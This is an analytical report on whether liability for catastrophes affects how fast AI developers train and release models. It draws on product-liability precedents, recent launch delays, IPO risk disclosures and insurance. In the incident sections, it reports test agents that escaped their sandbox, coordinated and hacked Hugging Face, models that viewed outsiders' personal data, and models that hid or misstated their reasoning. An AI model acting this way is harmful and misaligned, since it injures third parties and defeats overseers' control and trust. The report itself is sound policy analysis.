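The polymer suppliers' own patenting did not fall, even at DuPont, because implants were a small part of their business. Liability might therefore affect which customers a developer serves without making it train smaller models. The lawsuits surprised DuPont and cost it far more than it had earned from the product, so they resemble an AI catastrophe more than most device litigation does. But the cost, $40 million over ten years, was never likely to bankrupt DuPont.

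### Vaccines before and after 1986

American vaccine makers faced more and more lawsuits in the early 1980s, especially over DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) reports that suits against three DTP makers rose from 4 in 1980 to 73 in 1984. Plaintiffs sought $1.3 billion in the 1984 suits, more than 20 times that year's DTP sales, according to Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019). Plaintiffs usually collect much less than they seek, but a company deciding whether to stay in the market could not be sure of that.

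By 1986 only two companies still made the DTP vaccine for the American market, and the polio vaccine and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine each had only one manufacturer. Kim and colleagues note that rising production costs and a small market also contributed to companies leaving. A National Academies committee found that companies were unsure how far their responsibility for injuries extended, and that this discouraged production.

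Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation fund financed by a tax on each dose. Makers no longer had to pay for unavoidable injuries, though people could still sue them for negligence. New DTP suits fell from 255 in 1986 to 50 in 1989, and DTP cost 13% less in 1990 than in 1986 even with the tax, according to an executive at the vaccine maker Lederle quoted in the trade publication Pink Sheet.

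Kim and colleagues compared four vaccines covered by the 1986 law with others that it did not cover, using data from 1980 to 1995. Production of each covered vaccine rose by about 4 million doses a year relative to the others, mostly from the third year onwards. The law had no clear effect on the number of clinical trials. When the public insurance programme Medicare began paying for certain other vaccines, production rose by up to 20 million doses and companies ran about three more trials a year for each vaccine. These estimates are fragile because the 1986 law covered only four of the vaccines, but they suggest that lower liability had less effect on production and research than higher demand did.

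Philipson, Sun and Goldman found in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* that the compensation programme reduced prices without affecting vaccine safety. They argue that the FDA's requirements already determined how safe vaccines had to be. No American agency approves AI models the way the FDA approves vaccines, so this result is weak evidence about whether a liability cap would make AI developers less careful.

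The DTP claims were large enough to threaten the product, but they were also frequent, so the 1976 swine flu vaccine is a better parallel to AI catastrophe. The US government wanted to vaccinate most of the population, but insurers refused to cover the manufacturers. The manufacturers would not supply the vaccine until Congress agreed, in August, that injured people would sue the federal government instead. Nobody outside trials received a dose until October, so the companies were reacting to possible liability rather than to claims. The government later had to compensate people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

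In this case, removing liability clearly helped a vaccine reach the public sooner. But the vaccine makers had to confront the risk because insurers refused to cover it, whereas AI developers have released models without insurance that would cover a catastrophe. The vaccine makers could also expect the government to take over the liability, because it badly wanted the vaccine.

### Small aircraft and old claims

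American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover*. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in the 1980s, and Piper entered bankruptcy in 1991. The trade publication AIN (2024) reports that most people in the industry blamed liability, especially for planes still flying after more than 40 years. Small planes crash every year, so manufacturers faced this liability often and could insure against it, though at a high price.

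In August 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits over small aircraft more than 18 years after delivery. AVweb's *GARA* lists the exceptions, which include claims by people who were not aboard and cases where the manufacturer knowingly hid a danger from regulators. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would probably be people who were not using the AI, so a law with similar exceptions would leave most of their claims in place.

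Production then recovered. Cessna built a new factory in Kansas and delivered its first new 172, a popular four-seat plane, in January 1997. Piston aircraft shipments rose from just under 500 in 1994 to more than 1,500 about five years later, according to industry figures reported by Graham Warwick. Congress's auditors called the law the "most significant contributor" to the recovery, but also credited a strong economy and the growth of shared aircraft ownership.

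The auditors' conclusion is plausible, but the shipment figures alone can't prove it, because there is no similar industry without the law to compare them with. The recovery was also small relative to the earlier collapse. If liability had been the main cause of that collapse, limiting it would probably have restored more of the lost production.

Old claims also give a company no clear reason to stop making new planes. Closing its production line could spare Cessna lawsuits over future planes, but not over those it had already sold. The 18-year limit removed little of the expected liability on a new plane, since at a 10% annual discount rate, a $1 million claim due in 18 years is worth about $180,000 on the day of sale. The law may have helped mainly by leaving manufacturers with more money to invest.

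### Parent companies and toxic waste

A parent company normally doesn't have to pay its subsidiary's debts. But until 1998, some federal appeals courts made parents pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic waste if they controlled the subsidiary or could have. That year, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court limited this duty to parents that had directly operated the polluting site. The ruling gave new protection to parents with plants in those courts' regions, while parents elsewhere already had most of it.

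*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used this difference to study 6,953 parent companies. In the five years after the ruling, plants in the affected regions put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than comparable plants elsewhere. They also made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-preventing changes to their production processes. Output and employment did not noticeably change.

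The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries that were already less able to pay their debts. Shavell's theory of judgment-proof companies predicts this, since the ruling protected a parent only if its subsidiary could not pay for a cleanup. Shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the Supreme Court hearing, which suggests that investors also considered the liability.

Of the large statistical studies, this one examines the situation most similar to a cap on catastrophic damages. Cleanups cost $43 million on average, and the government has sought billions from some companies, enough to bankrupt a subsidiary. But toxic sites are much more common than AI catastrophes. The federal list contains more than 1,300, so managers could learn from other companies' bills. The estimates also depend on plants reporting their own emissions accurately.

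After the parent companies gained protection from liability, they took less care but did not produce more. If AI developers responded to a liability cap the same way, they would spend less on safety without training larger models. They might still release those models sooner, because skipping tests saves time as well as money.

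## Has legal risk changed the timing of AI launches?

Companies rarely say that they delayed a product because of legal concerns. Legal privilege usually lets them withhold their lawyers' confidential advice, even from people who sue them. The evidence about AI launches therefore comes mostly from public statements and internal messages that emerged in court. The table lists some of the best-documented delays and restrictions.

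| Product or training run | What the company did | Reason on record at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Google's early chatbots | Kept them from the general public from 2020 until March 2023 | Safety and reputation |
| Google's Bard in the European Union | Launched it two months later than in 180 other countries | Privacy regulation |
| Character.AI's chatbots | Ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 | News reports and regulators' questions |
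| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Limited it to selected organisations in April 2026, then released a similar model nine weeks later | Danger of hacking |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Withdrew it for about two and a half weeks in June 2026 | Government order |
| OpenAI's most advanced training | Paused part of it for two weeks in summer 2026 and postponed the largest run | Danger, after an accident |

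None of these companies said it feared having to compensate victims. Lawsuits probably did influence some of them, although they did not acknowledge it.

### Google's caution and Character.AI

Google had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed for a public release, but executives refused because the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness, according to the Wall Street Journal. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that wrong answers could damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. In February 2023, an advertisement for Bard, Google's rival to ChatGPT, included a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

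The New York Times reported in January 2023 that an internal Google presentation named copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks of AI. Those are ordinary legal problems for a large company, and none involves mass deaths. The presentation also showed that Google was reconsidering how much risk to accept after a rival had launched a very popular product, although the law had not changed.

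De Freitas and Shazeer had left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued Character.AI and Google. Character.AI announced new protections the same day and gave teenagers a more restricted model in December. A year after the suit, it said it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18.

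Character.AI attributed that last step to news reports and questions from regulators. But by then a judge had ruled that its chatbot was a product, and more families had sued, so the lawsuits were probably part of the reason. By the company's own count, under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, so it lost relatively little by giving them up, much as DuPont had lost little by leaving the implant market.

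OpenAI also changed ChatGPT after a lawsuit. The parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued in August 2025, and the company introduced parental controls about five weeks later. The next day it released Sora 2, a new video generator. Suits over harm to users seem to make companies quickly add features and restrict some customers, but not postpone other launches.

The claims have since become larger. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). It seeks up to $10,000 per violation, so the total could depend mainly on how a court counts violations. At the maximum, 100,000 violations would cost OpenAI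 $1 billion.

### Products that reached Europe late

Google launched Bard in 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the European Union. In June the Irish data protection regulator said Google had not given it enough information about privacy, and Bard launched in the EU in July. In 2024 Apple held back several AI features from European iPhones, citing an EU competition law. Meta kept a version of its Llama model that could interpret images out of Europe, blaming "unpredictable" regulators there.

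European regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for breaking privacy law, without waiting for an injured person to prove a case. They can also act quickly. In March 2023 Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks.

These cases are good evidence that legal risk can delay a launch when the penalty is large and likely. But the companies sold the same products elsewhere in the meantime, and there is no sign that they trained smaller models. Apple and Meta also wanted the EU to relax its rules, so they had a reason to blame regulation for delays that may have had other causes too.

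### Lawyers' warnings about pirated books

Copyright suits have revealed more about legal advice at AI companies than any other cases. In 2021 Tim Dettmers, a researcher working with Meta, wrote in an online chat that the company's lawyers had ruled out publishing models trained on a dataset that included pirated books. Authors who later sued Meta cited his messages. In February 2023 Meta nonetheless announced its first Llama model and disclosed that it had used the books from that dataset. If Dettmers was right, the lawyers delayed this use of the books, then changed their minds or were overruled.

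Messages released in January 2025 concern LibGen, a much larger pirate library. According to one internal memo, Meta's AI team was allowed to use it after the question was escalated to "MZ", evidently Mark Zuckerberg. The memo called the books essential for matching the best models and said that competitors were believed to use them too. Meta's conditions included deleting files clearly marked as pirated and never disclosing the use of LibGen. Legal risk thus led Meta to hide what it was doing, as it had led asbestos companies to do, but apparently did not delay training.

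The legal risk Meta took mostly worked out in court. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Meta's training on the plaintiffs' books was lawful, mainly because the plaintiffs had not shown that it harmed the market for their work. The case continued on a separate claim about how Meta had shared pirated files.

A ruling that month in a similar case against Anthropic contains the clearest written record of legal risk changing a frontier developer's behaviour. Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books to avoid what Dario Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog". It later became less keen on training on them "for legal reasons". In 2024 it hired a former leader of Google's book-scanning project, then bought and scanned millions of printed books. It kept releasing better models as it changed its data source.

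The judge ruled that training on books was lawful but that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated copies. The eventual settlement covered about 480,000 books. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company copies wilfully, so Anthropic could have owed up to about $72 billion for those books, more than the $61.5 billion at which investors had valued the company that March. In July the judge let the authors sue as a group, and less than three weeks later Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.1. In September it agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

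Anthropic kept launching models in 2025 while facing a claim over copied books that could have exceeded the company's value. It had already copied the books, so postponing Opus 4.1 would not have reduced what it owed for them. Aircraft makers were in the same position with their old planes. Waiting can, however, reduce what a company expects to owe for a future disaster, so Anthropic's behaviour in 2025 reveals little about how it weighs that risk.

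### Did OpenAI rush GPT-4o?

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Several lawsuits over suicides allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to beat Google. The Washington Post had reported something similar in July 2024, quoting an employee who said the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

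The tests in the Post's report were meant to find catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, while the suits concern harm to ChatGPT's own users. If the report is accurate, OpenAI's managers gave up testing time to gain a small lead over a competitor. That suggests catastrophic liability had little influence on this launch. However, the managers may have thought GPT-4o was too weak to cause a catastrophe, in which case even someone who took liability seriously would have seen little to gain from more tests.

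### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos

In February 2026 Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, after spending 24 hours checking whether it might damage internal systems. In testing, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April Anthropic kept the model from the public but gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*.

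Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers "largely" because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and its safety policy did not require the restriction. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, describes the aim as giving the software industry time to prepare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a general release would need safeguards that, as far as Anthropic knew, no developer had yet built.

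By 9 June Anthropic thought it had built sufficient safeguards, and it released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model that passes most requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would get round the safeguards on a wide range of requests, and had found none. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

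Anthropic did not mention liability when it explained the April decision or announced the June release. The restriction would have reduced its expected liability anyway, because a few dozen organisations under contract are much less likely to misuse a model than millions of strangers.

With Fable 5, Anthropic began retaining records of all customers' use of the model for 30 days to detect attacks. Those records could help victims prove which model an attacker had used, so a company worried mainly about being sued might have preferred not to have them.

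The April restriction may also have cost Anthropic less revenue because the company might have struggled to serve everyone with the computing capacity it had. Even in June, it planned to include Fable 5 in its ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, then remove it until it had more capacity.

The company's silence about liability is only weak evidence that liability played no part. Suppose a delay caused by fear of liability has only a 10% chance of leaving a public trace, and that this fear is equally likely to have caused all of three delays or none of them. Finding no trace in any of the three should lower the probability that it caused them all from 50% to only about 42%. Companies also have a reason to mention safety and leave out lawsuits, because safety makes them look better.

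### A model withdrawn in one evening

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government barred every foreign national from using it or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that is offered to selected users. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it saw no other way to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

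The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards, but considered it a minor problem that other companies' models shared. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Fortune (2026) reports that the company restored global access after the government relaxed the controls at the end of June.

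A lawsuit could hardly have removed a model so quickly, and the government did not have to prove that anyone had been harmed. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes an analyst who thought OpenAI might hesitate over its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. That loss would appear in the current quarter's results, unlike damages for a catastrophe. And a liability cap would not limit the government's power to withdraw a model.

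### The Hugging Face intrusion

The accident that comes closest to testing how a frontier developer reacts to catastrophic risk happened in July 2026. OpenAI's agents caused it, and the main victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, with some safeguards switched off, on 898 hacking problems, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents found ways to reach the internet, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers.

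OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and for longer on its largest planned run. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. She also reports that new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they must stop the run.

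OpenAI's explanations for the pause differ slightly. On 18 August, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and pointed to the hacking abilities of Astra, its next model. Eight days later, it listed delayed training runs among its responses to the intrusion. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) connects the slowdown to both the intrusion and Astra's abilities. OpenAI cited safety concerns both times and did not mention legal damages.

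The legal threat was also at an early stage when OpenAI paused. News of California's investigation appeared in early September. But Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", as Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports. OpenAI's lawyers could easily have foreseen in July that a lawsuit might follow.

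The prospect of paying damages for this one intrusion probably can't explain OpenAI's response. The agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face, and a two-week pause and 20% more computing could easily cost OpenAI more than any damages. The company must have feared something larger, perhaps a worse accident, a hostile government or the loss of public trust. It may also have feared a much larger legal claim after a worse accident, but it has not mentioned one.

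OpenAI also published many details that a victim's lawyer would want. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related fault in early July did not understand what this meant. The company had monitoring software but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI found that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

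OpenAI has thus largely supplied the proof of causation that victims often struggle to find in a negligence case. DuPont's lawyers, by contrast, coached staff on what not to write down. A company concerned mainly with lawsuits would probably have published less than OpenAI did.

Tightening security was legally safer than making these admissions. California, like most American states, generally doesn't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove earlier carelessness. Negligence law therefore does little to discourage a company from fixing a problem after an accident, though it may discourage the company from saying much about the cause.

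### California's suit

California sued OpenAI over the intrusion on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered and misled the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It calls this a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms the community as a whole. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

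OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it had produced since July. The company had made its main announced changes before California sued, so the suit itself can't have caused them, though the prospect of one might have contributed.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from taking these risks. That order could affect the company's pace directly, for example by requiring certain tests before a training run. A law that capped damages for victims would not normally prevent such an order.

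California also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. If the state wins on that point, developers will have a stronger legal reason to do what their published frameworks promise, though they can also reduce their legal risk by promising less. OpenAI's framework had committed it to pause development at the Critical level of hacking ability, according to Forlini, so breaking that promise over Astra could have led to a similar claim.

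### Models that staff don't want to release

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Her report of 24 November draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said the models had been hard to contain in internal tests and sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some insiders think the companies can solve these problems, while others want them to stop training new models.

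OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, to improve security. It did not say how long the delay lasted. The example is useful because most of the evidence about delays concerns release or the later stages of training.

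The employees worried about losing control of the models and about executives choosing profits over safety. Mills does not report any of them mentioning liability. But researchers who test models would be less likely than lawyers or directors to hear what a disaster might cost the company in court, so this is weak evidence about what the board discussed.

Some people inside and outside the companies have suggested that developers keep their most powerful models for internal use. This would protect a developer from product liability, though not from negligence claims if an internal model attacked another company, as OpenAI's did. The developer could also keep using the model to build the next one. A developer might therefore respond to legal risk by no longer selling its strongest models, without slowing its training.

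## What do developers' filings and insurance say about catastrophic liability?

A company rarely has to explain why it delayed a product, but one that sells shares to the public must describe what could cost investors money. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 has a risk section of about 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's when it went public, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, which includes Elon Musk's xAI.

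Length alone proves little. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, and few people expect its machines to kill anyone.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). AI systems might take harmful actions on a large scale without human involvement. The company's models have also become better at hiding their objectives, which may make their safety harder to measure.

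But Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most problems of controlling AI as routine, and plays down both the danger and how much it would give up for safety.

Anthropic expects several kinds of lawsuit, in which injured people could claim that a model was a defective product, that the company was careless, or that it failed to warn them (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). The company says the law has not settled whether AI is a product or a service, and that the answer could affect how much it owes.

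Anthropic's lawyers are particularly worried about its AI agents because the agents can work for days with deep access to a customer's systems. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic is also unsure whether its contracts would protect it from claims over what agents do. Contracts would help even less in a catastrophe, since most of the victims would not have signed one.

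Anthropic then warns that a catastrophe could cause more damage than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. So its lawyers have considered the kind of liability that a cap would limit, and have told investors that the company might have to pay most of it itself.

### Why companies list their risks

A risk section helps protect a company from lawsuits by its own shareholders. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if its registration statement misled them about something important. They don't have to prove carelessness, and they can recover up to the offering price. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83, so investors could in theory claim about $81 billion. If Anthropic hadn't disclosed the risk of a catastrophe and its shares had collapsed after one, it would have struggled to defend itself.

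The lawyers therefore had a strong reason to mention catastrophe even if no manager had ever delayed a model because of it. Public statements by Anthropic's staff made leaving it out even riskier. Before the filing appeared, The State of AI pointed out that if the company played down the danger, it would contradict one of its own senior researchers, Evan Hubinger, who had publicly put the chance of extinction above 10%. This may be why the filing admits that people inside Anthropic share the concern.

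Writing a warning also costs almost nothing, while delaying a model for three months could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Although fear of an $81 billion claim from investors evidently led to a very long document, fear of an even larger claim from victims wouldn't necessarily delay a launch.

The warning does not protect Anthropic from lawsuits by those victims and may help them. Lucas (2026), in *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity*, predicts that lawyers will cite it in litigation. In the virus example, the families could use it, along with Dario Amodei's public warnings, as evidence that the disaster was foreseeable. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company discusses risks to investors at length but hardly addresses risks to the public, and proposes a second prospectus for everyone else.

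The filings' accounts of past events are more informative than their warnings. A company can be sued for describing a problem as a possibility when it has already occurred. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, because its risk updates omitted a security flaw it had already found.

Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached real computer systems during hacking tests because a test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. The sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours. One early model found a password, took control of another organisation's system and viewed someone's personal data. Anthropic says it told everyone affected. It has since suspended some hacking tests it used to run before releases and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning.

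Anthropic's suspension of the tests shows a problem with using liability to encourage care, although the company has not said that it suspended them for legal reasons. Tests can injure outsiders, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by testing less, but it may then know less about the models it releases.

### Does any developer connect liability with its pace?

Anthropic warns investors that a severe accident could bring lawsuits. It also warns that it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if it finds that a model needs more testing, which could hurt its competitive position and customer relations (EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026)). None of the press accounts of the filing mentions a passage that connects these warnings, for example by explaining that extra testing would reduce the damages the company might owe.

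This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Securities and Exchange Commission discourages companies from softening a risk factor with reassuring points, so a risk section is unlikely to mention the financial benefits of caution. But Anthropic warns that its directors' duties to the public may conflict with shareholders' financial interests. If its managers expected liability to be expensive, they could have argued that caution serves shareholders too.

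Anthropic disclosed in the filing that it postponed pre-training a new model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This is probably the delay the company later mentioned to Axios without giving its length. A thief could use a stolen model to hurt people, and the victims could accuse Anthropic of poor security. But Anthropic would also lose its most valuable property to a competitor or a foreign government, which is reason enough to wait a month. The delay shows that the company will postpone training to prevent a serious loss, but reveals little about whether the risk of paying damages influenced the decision.

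Other large developers have written much less about catastrophe. Alphabet warned in its annual report for 2024 that unintended uses of its AI might harm privacy, employment or human rights and lead to lawsuits. Meta listed misinformation, bias and cybersecurity among the dangers of AI in its report for that year, and Microsoft has warned that flawed AI could make it legally liable. None of the three described liability as a reason to train smaller models or release them later.

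The difference in tone may have more to do with law than with attitudes. Investors who sue over an annual report usually have to prove that the company misled them deliberately or recklessly, so its lawyers have less reason to list every danger there than in an initial public offering.

SpaceX is a better comparison because it also went public in 2026. Musk, who controls it, has put the chance of "doom" from AI at up to 20%, but Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to give investors such existential warnings. If Mills is right, SpaceX did not give investors a similar warning, despite Musk's belief that the risk is high. A filing is therefore a poor guide to what a company's leader believes, as well as to what the company does.

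OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare. Its lawyers were working on one in September, according to Semafor, but Sam Altman has said the company won't list its shares in 2026.

### How much insurance do developers have?

The Financial Times reported in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (October 2025) that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though a person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than the $500 million of private insurance that each American nuclear site carries, and is 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout thinks commercial insurers could provide to one AI company.

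Anthropic has already faced a large claim that its insurance didn't fully cover. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company paid part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement itself. Before the settlement, its lawyers told the court that the possible damages were "unprecedented and potentially business-threatening". They clearly took such a large liability seriously once someone had sued, though they were also trying to persuade a judge.

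Sellers adds that Anthropic has given indemnities with no upper limit, which are promises to cover other parties' legal losses, however large. AI companies often make such promises to customers who worry about copyright suits. A company that feared unlimited liability above all else would avoid them, but a copyright claim is much easier to estimate than a catastrophe, and the promise helps sell the product.

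OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive, which is an insurance company that a business owns and pays premiums to. Google, Microsoft and Meta have used captives for risks such as cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has ordinary insurance and no captive, and is considering different arrangements as it grows.

A captive insurer leaves the risk with its owner, whose money still pays the claims. But it could make managers notice the risk, since the business units that create the risk would pay a premium each year. Victims can also reach the money more easily if the company has set it aside before a disaster. A small captive would run out of money quickly, however, and the owner would then have to cover the rest.

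Anthropic's own money now matters far more than its insurance. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public. It could now in principle pay a $20 billion judgment without the new investment that Trout thought it would need in mid-2025, though it has also promised to spend heavily on computing.

### Why insurers are excluding AI

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the large insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. By April 2026 state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

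Insurers can pay for house fires because most of their customers' houses don't burn down in the same year, but a fault in a popular AI model could injure thousands of customers at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a single failure that caused 10,000 losses at once.

Insurers also have trouble estimating the risk because they have no record of AI catastrophes and may be unable to test the most dangerous models. Ed Pocock, writing for the broker Gallagher, discusses this problem in the case of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026. Restricting the model probably made a disaster less likely, but it also made the probability harder for outsiders to estimate.

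Insurers already worried about "silent AI", their term for old policies that don't mention AI and may cover it by accident. Anthropic's prospectus gave them another reason to worry. The head of cyber insurance at Liberty called its warning about AI catastrophe risk "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*). Law360's *Anthropic 'Existential Risk' Alert Could Rock Insurance Market* also treats the filing as a message to an industry that is still trying to understand the technology.

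Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offering price on 19 November. Investors may still have considered catastrophic liability, because rationally accounting for it would barely have changed the price. If a model had a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster large enough to ruin the company, and the victims had a 50% chance of winning, the expected loss would be 0.25% of the company's value. Nobody could detect an effect that small in a price that moved by a third in one morning.

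The exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI. CSIS argues that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively forbidden. If a hospital's insurer won't cover mistakes by an AI agent, the hospital may refuse to buy the agent or ask the developer to accept the liability. Either would cost the developer money long before a catastrophe, and the exclusions could slow sales to cautious customers.

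The lack of adequate insurance against a catastrophe has not noticeably slowed training. Unlike the makers of the 1976 swine flu vaccine, AI developers have carried on without it, and they have been training and releasing larger models since at least 2025. No law requires them to have this insurance, and investors keep funding them without it. This is some of the better evidence that catastrophic liability has little influence on their pace, although a developer could also have considered the risk and decided that the profits were worth it.

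### What missing insurance does to incentives

Insurance can make a company more or less careful, depending on how the insurer sets the price. Suppose three months of testing would reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.5% to 0.3%, and victims would have a 50% chance of winning in court. The table shows what a developer that could pay the whole $10 billion would save by waiting to finish the tests. The figures exclude the insurer's costs and profit.

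| Insurance | Premium without the tests | Premium with the tests | What the developer saves by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | $10 million in expected damages |
| $300 million of cover at a fixed price | The same | The same | $9.7 million in expected damages |
| Full cover at a fixed price | The same | The same | Nothing |
| Full cover at a price that follows the risk | $25 million | $15 million | $10 million on its premium |

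Full cover at a fixed price is the worst arrangement for safety, because the insurer pays for the disaster and the developer has no financial reason to prevent it. Today's developers are closer to the first two rows. They would bear nearly all of a catastrophic loss, up to the value of their assets, so on paper they have almost the full financial incentive that liability can create. But skipping a test doesn't raise any bill they pay, so they respond to that incentive only if someone in the company estimates the risk and the managers believe the estimate.

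Directors' and officers' insurance is a partial exception. Anthropic disclosed that this cover is becoming more expensive, so its board sees a price for some legal risk. But that price mostly reflects the risk of shareholder suits, and testing one model for three more months would probably change it very little.

Without a large insurer, the industry may also spend too little on research that would help every developer. LawAI, a research institute, compares this with fire safety. Fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours. The owner has no reason to count that benefit, but a company that insures the whole street does. Suppose a better test for biological dangers cost $25 million to develop and reduced expected damages by $10 million at each of three developers. No developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all three would expect to save $30 million.

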